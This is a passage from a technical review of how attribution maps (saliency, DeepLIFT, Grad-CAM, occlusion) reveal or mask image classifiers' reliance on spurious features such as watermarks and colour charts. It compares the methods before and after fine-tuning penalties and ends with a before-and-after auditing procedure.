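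Suppression does not explain the whole pattern, because the watermark received the most attribution in networks that had never seen one and so had no chance to learn to subtract it. When the comparison includes those networks, the training data explains 8% to 31% of the variation. But the AUROC of those networks fell from 0.90 on plain images to 0.87 on balanced ones, so the unfamiliar watermark disrupted them, and some of the extra attribution was probably correct. Recording how much each network's logit changes when a watermark is added to the same photograph would help separate real effects from false alarms.

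In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole images. They trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles, with half of the animal images darkened and half of the vehicle images brightened. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced test images. For every method except Deconvolution, the lightness channel received a larger share of the attribution when the test image was brighter, whether or not brightness had predicted the class in training.

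It is uncertain how far these results apply to the four methods. They probably apply best to DeepLIFT with a black baseline, because its scores usually correlate closely with Integrated Gradients scores and it also tends to give bright areas more attribution than dark ones. But the two methods can differ on irrelevant regions, as they did in the random-patch experiment.

Saliency does not multiply by the pixel value, so brightness would not affect it in the same way, but it can respond to a watermark's sharp edges. The experiment provides no direct evidence about Grad-CAM or occlusion, which work differently from both. The same two kinds of network would be a good test for all of these methods.

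### Information in the maps that people cannot see

Some of these results support using attribution maps. Saliency often highlighted a hospital tag when the model relied on it, and the share of attribution it gave to visible watermarks roughly followed the expected share. A map can therefore help someone who already suspects a visible mark, if they have an image containing the mark and a comparable normal model to show how much attribution the mark would get anyway.

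Cardozo and colleagues defend the maps more strongly, arguing that they contain a lot of information about shortcuts, even in images without the mark, but that people cannot see it. To test this, they used two sets of computer-generated images of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and added a square, a stripe or random noise to one class. For each kind of mark, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not.

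They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single Integrated Gradients attribution map which kind of network it came from. The classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on maps from the other 30. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Mark | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 1.00 |
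| Stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.99 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right, even on unmarked images from outside the class that the mark accompanied. A person looking at the maps would see no obvious sign of a shortcut.

That result also raises a doubt about what the classifier detected. In a simplified version of the dSprites task with a stripe, the researchers tested artificial maps that showed exactly what each network should use. For images without a stripe from the other class, the score was 0.49, because both kinds of network should use only the shape. Real maps of dSprites images in the same situation scored 0.69, so they contained information that the artificial maps would not. Training on altered images may leave other traces in a network, and the classifier may have recognised those traces instead of the shortcut.

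Using this approach on a real model also requires many networks known to rely on the suspected mark and many that are not. An auditor who could train them would already know which mark to look for and could test for it directly, without a map.

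## The four methods on the same models, before and after fine-tuning

Bekkemoen and Langseth computed all four kinds of attribution map for the same classifiers, which none of those controlled tests did. They measured overlap scores on three datasets before and after fine-tuning each classifier to ignore the irrelevant region. Their main aim was to introduce the fine-tuning method, and they used the maps to check whether it worked. They therefore do not report some settings that affect the comparison, including DeepLIFT's baseline and occlusion's stride and fill value.

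### Corner squares, backgrounds and colour charts

The first dataset is decoy MNIST, which has images of handwritten digits with a 4 by 4 square in each corner. In the training images, the squares beside digit *y* have a shade of 255 − 25*y*, so a 0 has white squares (255) and a 9 has nearly black ones (30). In the 10,000 test images, the shades are random.

The second dataset has 25,000 photographs of dogs and cats, scaled to 227 by 227 pixels. A pretrained segmentation network produced the masks, which cover the backgrounds, so any errors in its outlines of the animals carry over to them. These backgrounds contain no obvious feature that repeats across images and predicts the label. The third dataset is Rieger and colleagues' version of the skin archive, with masks over the colour charts beside benign moles.

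Bekkemoen and Langseth trained LeNet, a small network from 1998, on the digits and AlexNet, from 2012, on the photographs. Both networks are much shallower than current classifiers. They also have fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM can put attribution in the wrong place because it averages gradients.

| | Digits | Dogs and cats | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
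| Network | LeNet | AlexNet | AlexNet |
| Training images | 54,000 | 22,500 | 19,488 |
| Training images with a mask | 189 (0.4%) | 1,012 (4.5%) | 292 (1.5%) |
| Epochs before fine-tuning | 1 | 765 | 997 |
| Epochs of fine-tuning | 17 | 16 | 1 |

An epoch is one pass through the training images. The classifier needed very few masks. On the digits, the 53,811 training images without masks still had squares that revealed the label.

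### Pushing activations towards zero

Many fine-tuning methods penalise the gradient inside the mask. Bekkemoen and Langseth penalise the activations of the last convolutional layer instead, because their networks are Bayesian. Each weight in such a network has a normal distribution rather than a single value, and training adjusts its mean and variance. An activation then also has a normal distribution for any image, so one can calculate the probability that it is near zero. The distribution of the gradient is unknown, and penalising it would also require second derivatives, which take more computation.

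For each image with a mask, the fine-tuning works as follows:

1. Shrink the mask to the grid of the last convolutional layer, marking every cell that touches the irrelevant region.
2. Select the activations in the marked cells, before the ReLU. Leave out those with a zero gradient, since they do not affect the logits.
3. Set the selected activations to zero and compute the usual loss for the label.
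4. Add a penalty for each selected activation that is unlikely to be zero.

If an activation has mean *γ* and variance *δ*, the penalty is the negative logarithm of its probability density at zero:

−log *p*(0) = *γ*² ÷ 2*δ* + ½ log(2π*δ*)

The first term falls as the mean approaches zero, and the second favours a small variance, so the activation ends up reliably close to zero. Another term in the loss keeps the weights near their starting distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The method needs no separate setting for the penalty's strength.

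Step 3 trains the later layers to classify the image without the marked cells, and step 4 trains the earlier layers to stop responding there. Neither step directly uses any of the four attribution methods, although Grad-CAM uses activations from the same layer.

### Twelve pairs of scores

Each entry in this table gives the average overlap score before and after fine-tuning, with the percentage change in brackets. The averages cover test images with masks, none of which Bekkemoen and Langseth used in fine-tuning.

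| | Digits | Dogs and cats | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.080 → 0.031 (−61%) | 0.396 → 0.384 (−3%) | 0.154 → 0.111 (−28%) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.078 → 0.019 (−76%) | 0.405 → 0.407 (+0.5%) | 0.145 → 0.124 (−14%) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.063 → 0.025 (−60%) | 0.441 → 0.379 (−14%) | 0.221 → 0.071 (−68%) |
| Occlusion | 0.181 → 0.050 (−72%) | 0.393 → 0.380 (−3%) | 0.250 → 0.148 (−41%) |
| Accuracy | 72.5% → 97.0% | 88.6% → 89.4% | 81.5% → 79.9% |

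The accuracy for skin lesions is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of malignant and benign images that the classifier labelled correctly.

The methods rank differently on each dataset. Before fine-tuning, occlusion gave the irrelevant region the largest share on the digits and the skin images but the smallest on the dogs and cats. Grad-CAM gave it the smallest share on the digits and the largest on the dogs and cats. With fine-tuning, DeepLIFT's score fell the most on the digits and the least on the skin images, and it rose slightly on the dogs and cats. An auditor who chose a method based on one dataset could easily choose the wrong one for another.

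The table has no error bars, but Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, give a rough idea of how much such numbers vary between training runs. They trained each of their networks five times on similar data and scored how much the maps highlighted the irrelevant region. For ordinary networks trained on digits with decoy squares, the standard deviation was 16% of the mean for gradient maps and 12% for Grad-CAM. Drops of 60% or more on the digits are therefore unlikely to be noise, but the 3% changes on the dogs and cats could be.

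The occlusion scores also come from a single window size per dataset, and another size could change the method's place in the ranking.

### Why the corner squares looked unimportant

The digits are the clearest case, because the classifier's accuracy of 72.5%, against 98.7% for a network trained without squares, shows that it relied on the squares. The squares cover 8.2% of the image, and saliency, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM gave them no more than that share of the attribution. Occlusion gave them 18.1%, or 2.2 times their share of the image.

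With a black baseline, DeepLIFT gives black pixels no attribution, so the area share is too low a standard for it. A better chance level is the score of the image's own pixel values, one of the reference maps that Clark and colleagues used. An average MNIST digit has as much total brightness as about 102 fully white pixels. If the ten shades are equally common in the test images, the squares add the equivalent of 36 more, so this map would have an overlap score of 36 ÷ 138, or 0.26. DeepLIFT's score of 0.078 is less than a third of that. This comparison holds only if the baseline was black.

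Occlusion's result is less impressive if the fill was black, because windows over the black background then get no attribution. If 3 by 3 windows move one pixel at a time and each lowers the classifier's output in proportion to the brightness it covers, averaging the overlapping windows gives the squares a score of about 0.20, slightly more than the measured 0.181. With a grey fill, covering the background would also change the image, and the fair chance level would be closer to 8.2%. The paper does not give the fill colour, so it is unclear whether occlusion really detected the shortcut before fine-tuning.

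Saliency's chance level is probably closer to the area share, because a gradient does not depend directly on the pixel's brightness. Grad-CAM's chance level is harder to estimate, because its coarse cells mix each square with the black area around it.

A map that scores near chance may still be accurate. A classifier that used only the squares would get about 10% of the test images right, so this one must have relied heavily on the digits too. An accurate map could therefore put most of its attribution on the digit and a modest share on the squares. It would help to compare images that the classifier got right with those it mislabelled according to the shade of the squares, because the squares should receive more attribution in the second group.

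Mixed reliance of this kind also seems difficult for attribution methods in general. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested ten methods on black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects: a letter, a large box and a small box. They trained networks to follow known rules and used new images to check that the networks had learned them. Under one rule, the small box determined whether the label depended on the large box or the letter.

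Most methods did reasonably well on average when a network used a single object, although every method failed in some cases. When the label depended on several objects, no method reached an average intersection over union of 0.5 with the objects the network used, and maps of networks that followed different rules became hard to tell apart. The digits classifier may be easier to explain, since it could add up evidence from the digit and the squares, but it too used more than one region.

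### The fine-tuned model as a reference

For the digits, the scores can also be compared with those after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned classifier was 97.0% accurate with random shades, so it relied much less on the squares, and its scores ranged from 0.019 to 0.050. A score of 0.08 is unremarkable compared with the squares' area, but it is more than twice what the same methods gave for the fine-tuned classifier. Comparing the two models therefore reveals the original classifier's reliance on the squares with all four methods, although three of them don't reveal it when a single score is compared with the area.

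The extra training alone is unlikely to explain the recovery in accuracy. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments on digits with decoy squares, ordinary networks reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images but only 78.9% on the test images. However, the fine-tuned model is not an ideal reference, because the penalty might lower attribution in the marked area by more than it lowers the model's reliance on that area. The network that Bekkemoen and Langseth trained without squares would avoid this problem, but they report only its accuracy, not its overlap scores on images with squares.

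Comparing scores across papers is risky because the name "decoy MNIST" covers several datasets. An earlier version had one square in a random corner. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) uses images in which a decoy fills one half and the digit the other, with the sides swapped at random. The paper suggests this probably explains why its results differ from those of Rieger and colleagues. By area, the chance level is about 50% for a decoy that fills half the image and 8.2% for the four squares.

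### Why Grad-CAM fell most on the photographs

On both photographic datasets, fine-tuning lowered Grad-CAM's score far more than any other method's, probably because the penalty acts on the activations that Grad-CAM uses to make its map. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation in the last convolutional layer by a weight. If fine-tuning pushes the activations over a colour chart to zero, Grad-CAM's values there also go to zero, whatever the weights are. This explanation is an inference from how the penalty and Grad-CAM work, and Bekkemoen and Langseth did not test it.

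A chart can still affect the output after that, because each cell in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to a block of 163 by 163 pixels, and so a chart influences many cells outside the marked ones. Grad-CAM shows the contribution of those cells at their own positions, outside the mask. Saliency and DeepLIFT trace that contribution back to the chart's pixels, and occlusion detects it when a window covers the chart. If the classifier still used the charts through neighbouring cells, Grad-CAM's score should fall sharply and the other three scores should fall less, as happened on the skin images.

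The results on the digits fit the same explanation. In a common version of LeNet, the last convolutional layer is an 8 by 8 grid of cells, each responding to a 14 by 14 pixel area. Only 16 of the 64 cells respond to any part of a corner square, and the shrunken mask marks exactly those 16. Setting them to zero would remove every path from the squares to the output. The scores of all four methods fell by similar amounts on the digits, as expected if the squares lost most of their influence.

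Friedrich and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a penalty favours the maps it acts on. They compared a penalty on the gradients inside the mask with a penalty on Grad-CAM maps. Their "wrong-reason" scores measure, in per cent, how much a map focuses on the irrelevant region, so lower is better.

| | Digits, gradient map | Digits, Grad-CAM | Skin, gradient map | Skin, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
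| Ordinary training | 23.1 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Penalty on gradients | 0.0 | 13.3 | 16.6 | 27.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 11.9 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 0.9 |

In this table, each penalty lowered the score of the map it acted on by a larger percentage than the score of the other map. On images of clothing with decoy squares, however, the penalty on Grad-CAM maps lowered the gradient score by 92% and the Grad-CAM score by 87%. Friedrich and colleagues also tested LIME, which neither penalty acts on. On the skin images, its score fell from 63.6 to 58.9 with the penalty on gradients and to 34.7 with the penalty on Grad-CAM maps. The Grad-CAM penalty therefore changed more than the map it acted on, but the change measured with LIME was much smaller than the Grad-CAM score of 0.9 suggested.

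This comparison does not include DeepLIFT or occlusion. Bekkemoen and Langseth revised their paper in 2024 as *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*. The revision uses four datasets and reports that their method worked better than adding training images with the irrelevant features masked.

Interpreting a rise in attribution on the relevant region requires the same caution. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained brain-scan classifiers to keep their Grad-CAM maps consistent when an image was flipped or cropped. The share of attribution inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Scores on the insertion test improved, but scores on the deletion test got worse.

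### Did the skin classifier stop using the charts?

All four scores fell on the skin images, and Bekkemoen and Langseth conclude that the charts affect the fine-tuned classifier much less. The accuracy figures support this less strongly than the maps do. The researchers tested each classifier on all the test images, then on only those without charts. In the second test, balanced accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.1%.

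The paper reports balanced accuracy and the share of malignant images classified correctly, which together give the share of benign images classified correctly. Since charts appear in 48% of benign images, that share can also be estimated separately for benign images with and without charts.

| Share labelled correctly | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Benign, no chart | 50% | 64% |
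| Benign, with a chart | about 97% | about 97% |

Before fine-tuning, the classifier did no better than chance on benign moles without a chart but was nearly always right about those with one. That is strong evidence that it used the charts as a shortcut, although images with charts may also differ in other ways, such as the camera or the patients. Fine-tuning narrowed the accuracy gap from about 47 percentage points to 33 and hardly changed the results for images with charts.

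Most of the change looks like a general shift towards predicting "benign". Among images without charts, the share classified as benign rose by 14 points for benign moles and by 11 points for malignant ones. Raising the threshold for classifying a mole as malignant would have a similar effect, whether or not the classifier still used the charts. The shift also led to a serious increase in missed malignant moles. If the test set has the same proportion of malignant images as the whole archive, it contains about 114 of them, and the number missed rose from 11 to 23.

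These figures cannot show how far reliance on the charts fell, because leaving out images with charts is different from removing the charts from the images. Pasting charts into malignant images, as Nauta and colleagues did, would measure the remaining reliance directly. DeepLIFT's fall of 14% would describe the change better if much of the reliance remained, and Grad-CAM's fall of 68% would if little did.

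The scores before fine-tuning are also hard to judge on their own. The paper does not give the average size of the charts, so a score of 0.154 could be well above chance or below it. The missing size matters less when comparing scores before and after fine-tuning, since the masks stayed the same.

### Attention to faces in the pet photographs

On the dog and cat photographs, where there was no strong shortcut to remove, saliency, DeepLIFT and occlusion hardly changed after fine-tuning, and accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Bekkemoen and Langseth describe the test set both as 5% of 25,000 photographs (1,250) and as 2,500, so the gain corresponds to either 10 or 20 images. Either gain is too small to show that the classifier improved.

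If the background filled 40% of the average photograph, a map unrelated to the model would score about 0.4, so scores near 0.4 do not mean that the classifier relied heavily on the background. The paper does not report the background's average area either.

Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.441 to 0.379, and in the published examples the highlighted area moved from the whole animal to its face. Bekkemoen and Langseth find this shift interesting because they had trained the classifier only to ignore the background. The way they shrink the masks may explain the shift. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 by 13 cells for images of this size, so each cell covers about 17 by 17 pixels. A cell counts as irrelevant if any part of it overlaps the background. Legs, tails and the edges of the body often share cells with the background, so they are penalized too. A large face is more likely to fill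 whole cells, which are not penalized.

When a Grad-CAM map is enlarged, some of the attribution near an animal's outline spills over the edge of the mask. If attribution moved from the outline to the face, less would spill over, and Grad-CAM's overlap score would fall even if the classifier had never used the background. Part of the fall could therefore have occurred because the classifier stopped using legs and tails, which are relevant evidence about the animal.

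## Other ways fine-tuning changes a map

A lower overlap score after fine-tuning is good news only if the model now relies less on the region. On the skin images, the four methods' scores fell by very different amounts, so they cannot all reflect the change in reliance. A map can change for three reasons:

- The model makes less use of the region.
- The penalty suppresses the quantity that the attribution method measures, such as the gradient, while the region still affects the output.
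- The extra training changes the map for reasons unrelated to the region.

These can happen together, and all three can produce the same darker map.

### Penalising the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty on the gradient inside the mask to the usual training loss. For one image, the loss is

−Σ *y_k* log *p_k* + λ₁ Σ (*m_d* · ∂(Σ log *p_k*) ÷ ∂*x_d*)² + λ₂ Σ *θᵢ*²

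where *p_k* is the probability of class *k*, *y_k* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, *m_d* is the mask value of input *x_d*, and the *θᵢ* are the network's weights. The first term rewards correct answers, the second grows with the gradient inside the mask, and the third keeps the weights small. Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size.

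They considered rewarding large gradients on the relevant pixels instead. But a gradient can rightly be small when an image is far from the model's decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

A test on images of 5 by 5 pixels shows that the penalty can change which feature a network uses. Either of two rules gave the right label: whether the four corners had the same colour, or whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Ordinary training always produced a network that used the corners, but training with a penalty on the corners produced one that used the top row. Masks for 50 images, 0.2% of the dataset, were enough to cause this change if every training batch included some of those images.

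When Ross and colleagues penalised both regions, accuracy fell to chance. A network that still used either rule would have stayed accurate, so the drop is evidence that the penalty reduced the network's reliance on those regions as well as the gradient there. However, they acknowledge that the accuracy figure may be misleading because they had to make the penalty so strong.

The penalty depends only on the slope at the training images, so it misses saturated features. In the two-square model, the penalty would be zero whenever both squares are bright.

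The reverse can also happen. With two classes, the gradient inside the penalty simplifies to

(*p₂* − *p₁*) × (gradient of *z₁* − gradient of *z₂*)

where *z₁* and *z₂* are the logits. The penalty is therefore zero for a patch that raises both logits equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. A saliency map of one logit could still highlight that patch after training.

### Penalising other attributions

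Any attribution that software can differentiate can take the place of the gradient. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, fine-tuned image classifiers with penalties on Grad-CAM, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. They also used B-cos networks, whose design lets software read off each pixel's contribution to a class score. Their loss has the form

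classification loss + λ × localisation loss

and they compared four versions of the localisation loss. One generalises the gradient penalty by adding up the squared attributions outside a box drawn around the object. Another, the Energy loss, is minus the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

Energy loss = −Σ *b*·*a*⁺ ÷ Σ *a*⁺

where *b* is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and *a*⁺ is a pixel's attribution with negative values set to zero.

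For a map without negative values, such as Grad-CAM's, this share is 1 minus the overlap score of everything outside the box. Training with the Energy loss therefore directly lowers the number an auditor would use to judge the result. A low overlap score from the same method then mostly confirms that the optimisation worked.

Such training with boxes on only 25 photographs, 1% of the training set, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by only 0.3 points. This small drop does not show whether the model relied less on backgrounds, because objects in the test photographs appeared with the same backgrounds as in training.

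A separate experiment with birds tests this. Every training image showed a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, while the test images also included the opposite combinations. For a B-cos network, the Energy loss with boxes on 1% of the training images raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%. The network therefore relied less on the background, but it still mislabelled about 44% of these birds. A different loss, which pushes attribution to fill the whole box, raised accuracy to 51.1%.

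Rao and colleagues also found that penalising an attribution method's maps at a deeper layer improved the same method's maps at the input. This comparison uses only one attribution method.

### Scoring the result with a different method

An attribution method that the penalty does not target gives a more independent measurement. Besides the two penalties, Friedrich and colleagues tested adding corrected images and rewarding attribution on the digit. Their wrong-reason score scales each map's positive values to between 0 and 1, then calculates the share of pixels inside the mask that exceed a threshold. It does not measure how much of the map's attribution falls inside the mask.

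These are the results in per cent for digits with decoy squares, including the accuracy on test images in which the squares had random shades:

| Training | Accuracy | Gradient map | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on gradients | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Corrected images added | 98.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |
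| Reward for Grad-CAM on the digit | 96.6 | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |

A network trained without decoys reached 98.8%, so the gradient penalty recovered nearly all the accuracy lost because of the squares. LIME and Grad-CAM also improved, which suggests that the network really relied less on the squares.

The row for corrected images is a useful comparison because that training did not target any map. Friedrich and colleagues added copies of the training images with random pixels in place of the squares. This network was as accurate as the one trained with the gradient penalty, and its Grad-CAM and LIME scores were only slightly higher, but its gradient score was 7.3, compared with 0.0 for the penalized network. The penalty therefore probably caused the last part of the fall to zero by suppressing the gradient itself. However, accuracy is a coarse measure of reliance on the squares, so the two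 networks may have differed slightly in how much they used them.

LIME's scores stayed above 30 even for networks that classified almost as well as one trained without squares. The fall from 59.8 to 32.1 gives a better impression of the change than the score of 32.1 alone, which might lead someone to conclude that the penalty had failed.

The reward for highlighting the digit produced the strangest results, because accuracy and Grad-CAM's score for the squares did not improve together on either dataset. On the digits, accuracy recovered, but Grad-CAM's score worsened from 38.7 to 46.8. On images of clothing with the same kind of squares, the reward improved Grad-CAM's score from 34.8 to 27.8, but accuracy stayed at about 58%, far below the 89.1% of a network trained without squares.

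Neither penalty improved accuracy on the skin images, which was 88.4% before and 88.1% or 88.4% after. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower wrong-reason scores as evidence that the penalties improved the explanations. They left images with colour charts out of the test set, so the accuracy figures do not measure how a chart would affect a prediction. After the gradient penalty, Grad-CAM maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which are another possible shortcut. A model can stop using one irrelevant feature and rely more on another that the mask does not cover.

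Most of these networks had the penalty from the start of training. In a test closer to fine-tuning, the researchers trained networks normally for 50 epochs, then switched on one of six correction methods. Four of the six, including both penalties in the table, restored test accuracy.

They also tried masks that covered neither the digit nor the squares. If a penalty works by making the network ignore the masked area, such a mask should hardly affect accuracy. With the gradient penalty, it raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for the correct mask. With Rieger and colleagues' method, which penalises a different attribution, it raised accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 for the correct mask. Almost all of that method's improvement on the digits therefore did not depend on the mask's location.

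### Changes that have nothing to do with a penalty

Fine-tuning can change a model's attribution maps without reducing its accuracy. Ordinary training choices can do this even when nobody intends to change the maps.

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, studied how the amount of fine-tuning affects maps. They added three to five artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults. The lesions in each scan were either all round or all irregular, and a VGG-16 network classified the scans by lesion shape. Because only the lesions determined the label, an accurate network had to use them.

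The researchers started from two pre-trained networks, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to tell men's brain scans from women's. They fine-tuned each to five depths, from one block of convolutional layers to the whole network, and kept the other layers fixed. They trained 15 networks at each depth and selected the most accurate ones for analysis.

They compared seven attribution methods, including saliency and DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros, on 2,371 scans that all the selected networks classified correctly. They measured top-*n* precision, the share of the *n* highest-scoring pixels that lay in the lesion, with *n* equal to the number of lesion pixels. Precision mostly rose with deeper fine-tuning, so fewer of the highest scores fell on the rest of the brain. For some combinations of method and pre-training, it levelled off or fell slightly at the second-deepest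 setting.

More accurate networks tended to have more precise maps, which could explain part of this trend, so Oliveira and colleagues also compared networks with similar accuracy. Among these, the networks pre-trained on brain scans had more precise maps for every method, although the ImageNet networks had been more accurate in the main comparison. An auditor who changed both the pre-trained network and the penalty at once could easily credit the penalty with an improvement that came from the pre-training.

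The study does not show that the less precise maps were wrong. The lesions' pixel values depended on the brain tissue underneath, so a network could use nearby tissue as a suppressor to cancel that variation. Deeper fine-tuning may have changed how much the networks used this tissue, how well the maps reflected what the networks used, or both. Precision also varied widely between scans, even for accurate networks, so comparing one image's maps before and after fine-tuning would be weak evidence.

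Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Probe* that the choice of loss for the final classification layer affected maps much more than the type of pre-training did. They kept pre-trained networks fixed and trained only a new classification layer, which held less than 10% of the parameters. They tested networks pre-trained with labels, without labels and with image captions, and made maps with methods that included Grad-CAM, LIME and Integrated Gradients.

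Gairola and colleagues compared the usual cross-entropy loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Binary cross-entropy gave maps that were more concentrated on the object and did better on deletion tests. They suggest this is because the usual loss does not change when the same term is added to every logit, while binary cross-entropy does.

In one demonstration, researchers built two classification layers that gave identical probabilities for every image but produced different maps. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and used layer-wise relevance propagation to map the logit of one class. The correct photograph received 65.7% of the positive attribution with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

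The result matters for fine-tuning because people often replace or retrain the final layer. If they also change the loss, an irrelevant region's overlap score can rise or fall even when the region's effect on predictions stays the same.

### How studies from 2026 judge corrections

Two studies from 2026 judge corrections mainly by how the classifier behaves and use attribution maps for other purposes. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting a trained classifier. They divided the test images into four groups by class and by the presence or value of the shortcut, then measured the average accuracy of the groups and the lowest group accuracy.

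One of the five methods, RR-ClArC, is a relative of the gradient penalty. Instead of marking pixels, it finds a direction *v* in a hidden layer that represents the shortcut, and penalises

(gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations · *v*)²

This approach can handle a shortcut without a fixed location, such as a colour cast that differs between hospitals. Another method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters images until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher picks out the altered images whose true class has not changed, and the classifier trains on these as well.

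The researchers made the task hard by using only 1,000 images for most datasets, with as few as ten in the rarest groups. In one set of face images, the opacity of a watermark matched the label "smiling" or "not smiling" in 98% of the training images. The uncorrected classifier's accuracy on the worst group was 7.3%. RR-ClArC raised it to 32.6% and CFKD to 51.2%, so both corrected classifiers still made many errors that the watermark could explain. On one set of tissue images, RR-ClArC raised the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 54.9% but lowered the average from 75.4% to 75.1%.

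CFKD, which Bender had helped develop, had the highest average accuracy on six of nine datasets. Its teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. The validation sets usually had only two images from each rare group, so choosing the best version of any method depended partly on luck.

This study instead used attribution maps to sort the training images into groups when nobody had labelled the shortcut. The sorting worked reliably only when the shortcut was a simple change in background brightness. On the faces, it assigned 30 images to one of the rare groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. With these group labels, the worst group's accuracy after RR-ClArC was 12.6%, compared with 32.6% with the true labels. Delzer and Bender also found that maps that looked clear to a person did not necessarily lead to better groups.

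Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use attributions to decide which layer to correct. They apply a variant of Integrated Gradients to an image without the shortcut, using the same image with the shortcut as the baseline. At every layer, the attributions add up to the same change in output, which makes the layers comparable. The method then edits the weights of the chosen layer so that the image with the shortcut produces the same activations as the image without it.

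They judge the result on shortcuts by the difference in accuracy between images with and without the feature. These are the percentages for skin images with colour charts:

| Model | Without charts | With charts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 20 cleaned images | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| Edited with 10 cleaned images | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

The edit nearly eliminated the difference and hardly affected accuracy on images without charts. Ordinary fine-tuning more than halved the difference but lowered accuracy on both kinds of image.

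A small difference in accuracy between images with and without the shortcut is not enough to show that a correction worked. In a test on CIFAR-10, a method that removes the shortcut's direction from a hidden layer reduced this difference to 0.2 percentage points, but only because the classifier got most images in the affected class wrong. Its accuracy on that class was about 17% with or without the shortcut.

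For BlockMNIST, Yang and colleagues use a leakage score and attribution maps. Their edit lowered the score from 3.60 to 2.42 and left accuracy at about 99%. They take the original leakage as a sign that the network used the line pattern in the block without a digit. But Shah and colleagues' networks did not rely on that pattern, so the edit may have changed only the map. Blacking out the pattern before and after the edit could test this.

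### A before-and-after procedure

An auditor can combine these checks to find out why a map changed:

1. Choose test images that contain the irrelevant region, and use the same images and masks before and after fine-tuning. Keep DeepLIFT's baseline, occlusion's window, stride and fill value, and Grad-CAM's layer the same.
2. Explain the same output in both models. For two classes, use the difference between the logits.
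3. Fine-tune a control copy of the original model for equally long without the penalty. A second control with the penalty on an arbitrary region would show whether the location of the mask matters.
4. Make maps with a method that the penalty does not target. Record the total attribution inside the mask as well as the overlap score.
5. Remove the region from the test images or randomise its contents, and record how much the logit difference and the predictions change in each model. If possible, also add the feature to images of other classes and calculate the spurious score.
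6. Compare accuracy on images with and without the feature, separately for each class.

Occlusion suits step 4 after fine-tuning with a penalty on gradients or Grad-CAM, because it uses only the model's outputs. DeepLIFT is less independent of a gradient penalty because, in a ReLU network, its multipliers equal the gradient unless some units switch on or off between the baseline and the image. For step 5, the auditor should use a different fill from the one in the occlusion maps, so that an unnatural fill does not distort both results in the same way.

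If the overlap score falls after fine-tuning with the penalty, the other measurements suggest a cause:

| Effect of removing the region | Control copy's overlap score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes smaller | Unchanged | The penalty reduced reliance |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The penalty suppressed what the method measures |
| Unchanged | Also falls | Further training changed the map |

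If removing the region also has less effect on the control copy, further training reduced reliance on it even without the penalty. Real results will often fall between these cases. Repeating the fine-tuning from several random starting points would show how much the scores vary by chance.
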